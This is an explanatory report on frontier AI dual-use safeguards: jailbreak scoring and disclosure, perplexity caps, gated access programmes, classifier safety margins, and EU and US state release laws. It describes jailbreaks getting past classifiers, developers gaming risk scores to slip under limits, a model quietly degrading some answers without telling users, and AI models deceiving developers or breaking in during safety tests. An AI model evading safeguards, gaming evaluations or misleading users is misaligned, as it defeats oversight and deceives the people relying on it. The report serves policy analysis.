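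Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale and want other developers to work on it and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They argue more broadly that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Many developers offer no official channel, and most existing programmes require confidentiality agreements that can stop researchers from warning governments or other developers. Developers also grade jailbreaks themselves, often by rubrics that researchers can't see, and a company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to understate the severity of a successful jailbreak.

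They propose that researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrode the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Eventually, they want a separate organisation to grade reports for all companies.

Even a good scale doesn't help if nobody reads the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that people could use it to get step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

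### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's framework as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way of rating software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst describes how an attacker could reach a flaw and what damage would follow, and a published method converts that description into a score. The Log4Shell flaw, for example, has the maximum score of 10.0.

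Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10.0, because that score covers features of the flaw that do not change over time. The CJS level for finding it has fallen to zero. Both scores are reasonable, because an unpatched server is as exposed as it was in 2021, but a model that finds a famous flaw gives an attacker nothing new. The drawback of measuring against what attackers can already do is that one company's careless release can lower the ratings of other companies' jailbreaks.

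FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, warns that the base score measures severity, not risk. A flaw rated 9.8 in a program that nobody uses is less urgent than one rated 7 that criminals are exploiting. CJS includes more relevant circumstances, but it has no axis for how many attackers would use a jailbreak.

CVSS also shows the problem with doing arithmetic on ranks. Version 3.1 assigns 0.85 to flaws that attackers can reach over the internet and 0.55 to those that need local access, then multiplies that value by scores for other categories. Spring and colleagues (2018) objected in *Towards Improving CVSS* that the formula treats ordered categories as measured quantities without a published justification. For version 4.0, FIRST replaced the formula with a method based on experts' rankings of groups of flaws.

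The same mistake is easy to make with a risk matrix, which ranks likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ranks. Suppose likelihood rank 3 covers 1% to 10%, severity rank 3 covers harm from 100 up to 1,000, and severity rank 4 starts at 1,000. Release A, with a 1% chance of harm of size 1,000, scores 3 × 4 = 12. Release B, with a 9% chance of harm of size 900, scores 3 × 3 = 9, even though its expected harm is 81, about eight times A's 10. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such tables can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

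Adding scores, as CJS does, is more defensible if each extra point makes a jailbreak several times worse, because adding points then corresponds to multiplying their effects. But this still assumes that a point means the same on every axis. A jailbreak with scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0 has the same total as one with 1, 2, 1 and 1. The first gives experts dangerous new abilities but is hard to find and use, while the second gives a small benefit to many people. Whether they are equally severe depends on who the attackers are, which the total doesn't measure. Evaluators can correct for this by raising the level when the total seems too low.

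### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using a single measure to decide how far the most advanced models may go, a much larger decision than whether to release one model. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits on how far models may go, with safeguards required before each step up.

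Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss,

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

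Under the proposal, each developer would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until researchers could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would account for better training methods. This matters because, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is below the compute threshold in California's law.

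OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Models would take more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current loss at the earlier rate, but only about four months at the later rate.

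The measure has practical problems because scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and another into 200, the second will have a higher loss per token even if both predict the whole passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would fix this token problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

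Pachocki himself acknowledged further problems. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, a given value doesn't correspond to a particular dangerous ability, and the measure doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concentrated on the last of these. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's losses with the models' results on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal gives these figures:

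| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities, but not an upper one.

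A cap on pretraining could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, since developers would move effort from pretraining to unrestricted methods.

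Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the cap. A company could then advance very quickly if it broke the agreement or the cap were relaxed, and anyone who stole those methods could use them immediately. But even a temporary delay gives researchers more time, and companies could later add limits on other kinds of progress.

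Kaplan proposes replacing the single limit with several measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measurements seem a better basis for a limit, although they lack the simplicity that made perplexity attractive, and the companies would have to agree on how to weigh them.

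None of these measurements is specific to dual-use capabilities. A developer could remove dangerous biology from a model's training data and hardly change its loss on computer code. Perplexity might therefore help a developer decide when to test a model or slow its development, but deciding whether to release it would still require evaluations in biology and cybersecurity.

### When developers optimise the score

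If a risk score decides whether a model is released, the developer has a reason to improve the score by whatever means is easiest. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example for perplexity. A company could train a highly capable model to assign zero probability to the letter Z, so that a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. The model would then have the worst possible score and stay within any capability limit based on perplexity. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to distinguish from ordinary design choices.

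The same can happen with xAI's rule that a deployed model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. Suppose a model answers 8 of 100 test requests and fails. The company could train it to refuse requests that resemble the test until it answers only 4. If attackers phrase their requests differently, the model may still answer 8 in 100. Testing with unfamiliar prompts, as OpenAI did with Astra, helps.

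Developers have strong reasons to bring a risk score below a limit and few to push it above. A high score is therefore usually more trustworthy than a low one, just as success in a capability test proves more than failure. This supports a rule that a high score can be enough to block a release, but a low score can't be enough to approve one without further evidence. The CJS scale is similarly cautious, because evaluators can raise a level but not lower it. Blocking releases on a high score would sometimes hold back a useful model because of a faulty estimate, so the developer would need a way to appeal to evaluators it does not control.

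## How are access and individual responses restricted?

A developer that decides against a general release can still give selected users access to the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access so they could find and fix flaws in their systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

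Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits to give defenders a head start on patching.

Anthropic soon added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the group, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) put the total in June at about 200 firms. Adding a partner helps more defenders, but it also creates another place where an employee could misuse the model or an intruder could take over an account. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance of such a failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200.

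Access to a model makes software safer only if people fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck, because the model finds them faster than people can deal with them.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

In June, Anthropic released one model as two products. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which didn't have the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version that kept the cyber safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones.

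The two products differ in risk only because of their safeguards and users, so the release decision depends on how well Anthropic can control both.

The arrangement gives the public most of the model's ability in other subjects. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark. On a scientific research benchmark, their next versions scored 74.6% and 75.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

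### Who gets the less restricted models

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself. In October it moved them into an expanded programme, described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), that other security professionals can apply to join. OpenAI has a similar programme, and its *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists what the programme unlocked for GPT-5.5.

| Access | Who qualifies | What it unlocks |
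|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Security monitoring, incident response, malware analysis |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and similar work |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, including existing Glasswing members | The fewest cyber blocks |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders working in authorised environments | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, testing patches |
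| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Specialised users who pass stronger verification | Writing exploits, penetration testing |

OpenAI's default model already helped anyone review code and write patches. Its current programme, Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers, Blue and Red, and applicants choose between them according to their organisation's needs and eligibility.

OpenAI lets verified users work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, because an identity check doesn't establish that a user may attack a particular computer. It also prohibits them from building the less restricted model into products for their own customers, who would otherwise get it without verification.

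Verified accounts are attractive to thieves. According to a Korean forum summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), higher tiers bring fewer blocks but stricter identity and security requirements. Even Defense Access users must adopt phishing-resistant sign-in by December 15 and stop using API keys, which are strings of text that work for anyone who copies them. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* states that the company's usage policy applies in full at every tier.

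The biology programmes check institutions more closely. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time Mythos 5.1 launched.

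Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. This is a reasonable concern because a small security firm may lose business to a rival that the developer approved first. Letting individuals apply reduces the problem, but only for the lowest tier of access.

Anthropic has also built Mythos into defensive products, as it describes in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Claude Security, for example, uses the model to scan a customer's code and suggest patches for a person to review. The customer benefits from the model's skill but cannot give it arbitrary instructions.

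### One request through the gate

If a hospital programmer asks Fable 5 to fix a known flaw in the patient portal's login page and then to write a program that exploits the flaw, a classifier first assesses the request. Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories when it brought Fable 5 back in July.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
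| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs | Allow |

Fixing a known software flaw is benign, but writing an exploit for it is high-risk. Security staff routinely write exploits, and whether writing one is legitimate depends on who does it and what authorisation they have. A classifier can't determine either from the request, so it blocks authorised staff as well as attackers.

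A harmless-looking request can still produce a dangerous answer, so developers check the output too. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers check the answer as the model generates it. If they detect a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the system may pause the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the whole conversation. The system withholds the answer if the larger model judges it unacceptable.

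The user then gets an answer, a refusal or a reply from a weaker model. Fable 5 normally passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. This makes a mistaken block less harmful, because the hospital programmer still gets some help. CyberScoop noted that Opus 4.8 still has impressive cyber abilities, though not unique ones.

Rerouting protects against misuse only while the fallback model is much less dangerous. In November, Fable 5.2 still sent flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 rather than a newer Opus model, probably because the newer models were too capable at cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that, without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a cyber benchmark where the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Developers who use Fable 5.2 through its API must set up the fallback themselves.

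From June, Anthropic required all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, to be stored for 30 days, even for business customers. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee viewed it. Stored conversations can reveal attacks that classifiers miss because they are split across several requests.

Business customers objected to the loss of privacy, and Anthropic developed a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated monitoring still runs there, but by default the customer does any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention, which makes it harder for Anthropic to find attacks spread over many requests.

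Flagged activity can lead to a review of the whole account. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of an ordinary user's requests at random, the chance of three or more flags in 20 requests is about 0.1%. An attacker would get three flags quickly, but a penetration tester would too, so OpenAI also looks at the context and other signs of risk.

Willison (2026) drew attention to a restriction that Anthropic disclosed when it launched Fable 5. For certain work on developing AI, the same model would respond but give less effective help, and the user would not be notified. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened its response, and so could not challenge the restriction.

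### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls the gap between where blocking begins and where serious harm begins a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A classifier might score requests for danger from 0 to 100 and block everything at 50 or above, even though serious harm begins at 80. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points would get a request of 65 through, because the classifier would score it at 45. A request of 80 would score 60 and still be blocked. The margin protects against weak jailbreaks as well as the classifier's ordinary mistakes, but a jailbreak that lowers scores by more than 30 points would let some seriously harmful requests through.

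Anthropic's launch tests suggested Fable 5's safeguards were hard to defeat. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Another partner tried single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But attackers can make a series of requests. UK AISI also made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief test.

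The margin also caught a lot of ordinary work. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes IBM security researcher Valentina Palmiotti as saying that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another researcher said a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

In June, after the reported jailbreak that preceded Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to one known technique, and an attacker with a new one might succeed much more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

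With Fable 5.1, Anthropic narrowed the cyber safeguards again. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Anthropic now let everyone use the model to find software flaws, but still redirected requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests. This rule change accounts for part of the reduction, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier had become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

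### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. For example, if 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that blocks 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Harmful requests blocked = 100 × 0.99 = 99

Harmless requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

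Only about one blocked request in 102 is harmful. A developer that banned every flagged user would therefore punish mostly innocent people.

A wider margin catches more harmful requests, but each additional one caught means wrongly blocking a larger number of harmless requests. The table uses invented error rates for three settings of the same classifier.

| Margin | Share of harmful requests caught | Share of harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
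|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 |
| Wide | 99.9% | 5% | 99.9 | 49,995 |

Moving from the narrow setting to the medium one blocks about 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request blocked. Moving from medium to wide blocks about 44,000 more for each additional harmful one. If each mistaken block costs a user $1 in lost time, the wide setting is worth choosing over the medium one only if stopping a harmful request prevents more than about $44,000 of expected damage. That could easily be true for a biological weapon, but not for a minor computer crime.

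If rerouting to the weaker model cuts the cost of each mistake to 10 cents, the wide setting is worthwhile if it prevents at least about $4,400 of damage.

A second check also helps. If a larger model reviews everything the medium setting flags, clears 95% of the harmless requests and confirms 98% of the harmful ones, the system blocks 97 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. The larger model costs more to run, but it reviews only about 1% of the traffic. The benefit would be smaller if both models tended to make the same mistakes.

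Real safeguards show a similar trade-off. If the refusal rates from SecureBio's tests applied to the million requests, GPT-6 Astra would refuse 17 more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also about 37,000 more harmless ones. The increase in refused harmless requests would probably be smaller in practice, because SecureBio's questions were all about biology and most ordinary requests are not close to anything the models would refuse.

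Developers seldom publish both how often their classifiers block harmless requests in real traffic and how often they miss harmful ones. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this figure combines correct and mistaken blocks and leaves out the harmful requests that the classifiers missed.

### Training models to give partial answers

Developers can also train the model itself to give only the safe part of an answer. OpenAI introduced this approach, called safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models learned to judge the request and then either help fully or refuse, so they could give full help to a user who disguised a harmful purpose and refuse an honest user whose question sounded alarming.

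Safe-completion training instead focuses on the answer, penalising unsafe answers according to how much harm they could do and rewarding safe ones for being helpful. OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with o3, which it had trained to refuse harmful requests. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use questions and more helpful overall, and its unsafe answers were less severe.

A partial answer to the hospital programmer might identify the faulty line and supply a patch but leave out the exploit. The programmer could then repair the portal, but it would be harder to confirm that the flaw is real without a working demonstration. An attacker who received the same answer would learn where the flaw is and may be able to write the exploit without help. Partial answers work best when the omitted part is the hardest to produce. Developers still need classifiers because a jailbreak can bypass the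 model's training.

### Later changes to the biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It reasoned that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

Harmful and beneficial biology can look alike even to experts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

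Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, the August 7 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could then get Fable's help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

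A developer that only raises the threshold for blocking gets fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Better rules and training data can reduce both. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement doesn't include the rate at which the classifier missed them, so it is unclear whether the 85% reduction made the system less safe.

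### Why published weights need a different test

Response gates work only while the developer runs the model. In the base-rate example, the medium setting let one of 100 harmful requests through. If the weights were public and someone trained away the model's refusals, all 100 would get through, and attackers could try as often as they liked without risking an account. Blocking 99% of harmful requests on the hosted version therefore doesn't justify publishing the weights.

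Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable a skilled attacker could make them in biology and cybersecurity. It trained the larger model further to maximize those capabilities and concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold. The test did not count safeguards that an attacker could remove.

Even a good test of a model's capabilities can go out of date. Suppose a model falls just below a threshold when its developer releases it, and a year later someone finds a training method that takes it above. If the model is hosted, the developer could add a classifier or withdraw access that day, but could do neither if the weights had been published. This is a reason to leave a larger safety margin before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a service.

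Publishing a model's weights has benefits that access programmes can't match. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to anyone, and a security researcher can use it without a company's approval. A developer that justifies publication by saying equally capable weights are already public should also compare how easily attackers can adapt and run each model, since a smaller model with the same test scores could give the same ability to many more people.

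## What do European and American state laws require before a release?

Developers decide how to vet users and set their classifiers, but some governments also impose legal duties. The EU and California already do, and New York and Illinois will start on January 1, 2027. None of the four requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

The EU's rules come closest to a legal test that a model must pass before release. A developer that signs the Code of Practice promises to release a model only after judging its risks acceptable under criteria the developer set beforehand. The state laws require large developers to publish their own criteria and follow them, but don't specify how strict those criteria must be.

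### From notification to risk tiers in the EU

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these duties in detail, in ten commitments.

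The process starts when the developer notifies the Commission that a model has reached or will reach the compute threshold. The developer must then approve a safety framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

The framework resembles the company policies described earlier, with a few additions. The developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. It must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

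The Code then requires every signatory to analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, gathers information such as past incidents and the abilities of competing models, and evaluates its own model. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, which can reveal abilities that nobody thought to test for.

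The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the estimate as a range of probabilities and costs, or as a word such as "moderate". This spares developers from inventing precise figures, but the AI Office may be unable to compare two companies' estimates.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer sorts models into risk tiers. It must define the tiers by measurable capabilities and may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model being assessed. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at the top cybersecurity level of its own framework, and the Code requires a developer in that position to define a higher tier. Reaching a tier determines which safeguards the developer needs and doesn't by itself block a release.

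The developer must also leave a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The Code gives no figure for this margin and requires only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk". As an invented example, suppose a tier begins when a model can break into 50% of a set of well-defended test systems, and a new model breaks into 38%. Outside testers have usually scored 8 percentage points higher with the developer's models than its own staff have, and the developer expects new tools to add another 6 points within months. It should then plan for 52% and treat the tier as reached.

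### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The developer must judge each risk separately and then the overall risk. It may continue developing, using or selling the model only if it finds all of these risks acceptable, so the rule covers internal use as well as public release.

If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must add safeguards before going further, and withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary. It then repeats the whole analysis with those safeguards in place. For example, a developer could find a model too dangerous for the public, limit it to vetted security firms, and conclude in the second analysis that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code lists this kind of staged access among its examples of safeguards.

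The developer makes this judgment itself, so it has a conflict of interest. One way to address this under the Code is to have an executive who doesn't run research or products monitor the risks. Under the Code, a company that does this and adopts a few related arrangements has divided responsibility properly.

Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. A developer that relies on either exception must justify it to the AI Office. The second exception could matter a lot in biology and cybersecurity, where few people have both the expertise and the security arrangements to test a dangerous model.

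After launch, signatories must normally give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they usually can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These evaluations could reveal abilities that the pre-release tests missed, though the public already has the model by then.

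### The Model Report

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and state the conditions that would invalidate the justification. It also gives the evaluation results, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use those samples to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or something else, such as repeated refusals.

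The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model reaches the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The office doesn't have to read or approve the report before the launch.

A developer can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any major changes to the wider risks, but this version can omit the test results and samples. The AI Office might therefore have the developer's argument without most of the evidence for about three weeks after launch.

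The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary of the report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply to every developer that sells a systemic-risk model in the EU. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code. The European Commission says developers that don't sign must show it by other means. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof, so a signatory that follows it could still be in breach of the Act.

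*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

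The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require developers to reduce serious risks, and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies replace their models quickly, so this extension probably covers few of the models that matter most for dual-use risks, except those with published weights, which people can keep using for years.

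### What the state laws require at release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects its weights. It must also describe how the company reviews all of this when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

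A large developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part, and it can be included in the model's system card. A developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part, whereas a signatory to the EU's Code can forgo them only under one of the Code's two exceptions.

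New York's amended RAISE Act is almost the same as California's SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls their scope identical, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. New York's law requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework (New York State Senate, 2026), while California's requires only a description of their approach. New York's law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can add reporting requirements later.

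Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Its law requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can verify a company's claims more easily.

All three laws share a definition of catastrophic risk that is narrow for dual-use capabilities. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biological risk counts only if the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a weapon, and a cyber risk only if the model carries out the attack with no meaningful human oversight.

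The cyber part of the state definition therefore seems to exclude a criminal gang that uses a model to write an exploit but plans and runs the attack itself, however much damage the attack does. Company frameworks often cover this kind of help, and the EU's Code is not limited to attacks without human oversight. The state definition would fit better if attackers mostly had models carry out attacks on their own. This is becoming more common, but most attackers don't use models that way today.

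The definition also excludes information that people could find in a substantially similar form elsewhere, as long as the source is not another AI model. A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too.

### Internal use and incidents

The states also require large developers to send confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These go to emergency management agencies in California and Illinois and to the new office in New York, by default every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York and Illinois must agree to the change.

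| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework due from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

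New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. California's 15-day period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company there could spend several days confirming a suspicion before the period starts.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. Theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control over a model, is a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or bodily injury. A company could therefore have its most dangerous model stolen and have no duty under these laws to tell the state that week. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic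 risk.

The EU's Code has a broader list of reportable incidents, and its deadlines depend on the type of harm. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, and two if a model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. An incident counts even if the model's role was indirect or is only reasonably suspected.

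The break-ins by AI models during safety tests in 2026 probably didn't qualify as critical safety incidents under California's law, because nobody is known to have been hurt. Under the Code, at least the worst of them would probably have counted as serious cybersecurity breaches. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment) supports California's law but says the state still has to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

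### Penalties under the state laws

Under all three laws, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misses a deadline for reporting an incident, makes a materially false statement about its framework, or fails to follow it. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Private citizens can't sue under the New York and Illinois laws.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. A court case could still hurt such a company, because customers, employees and other regulators would learn that it had broken its own safety rules.

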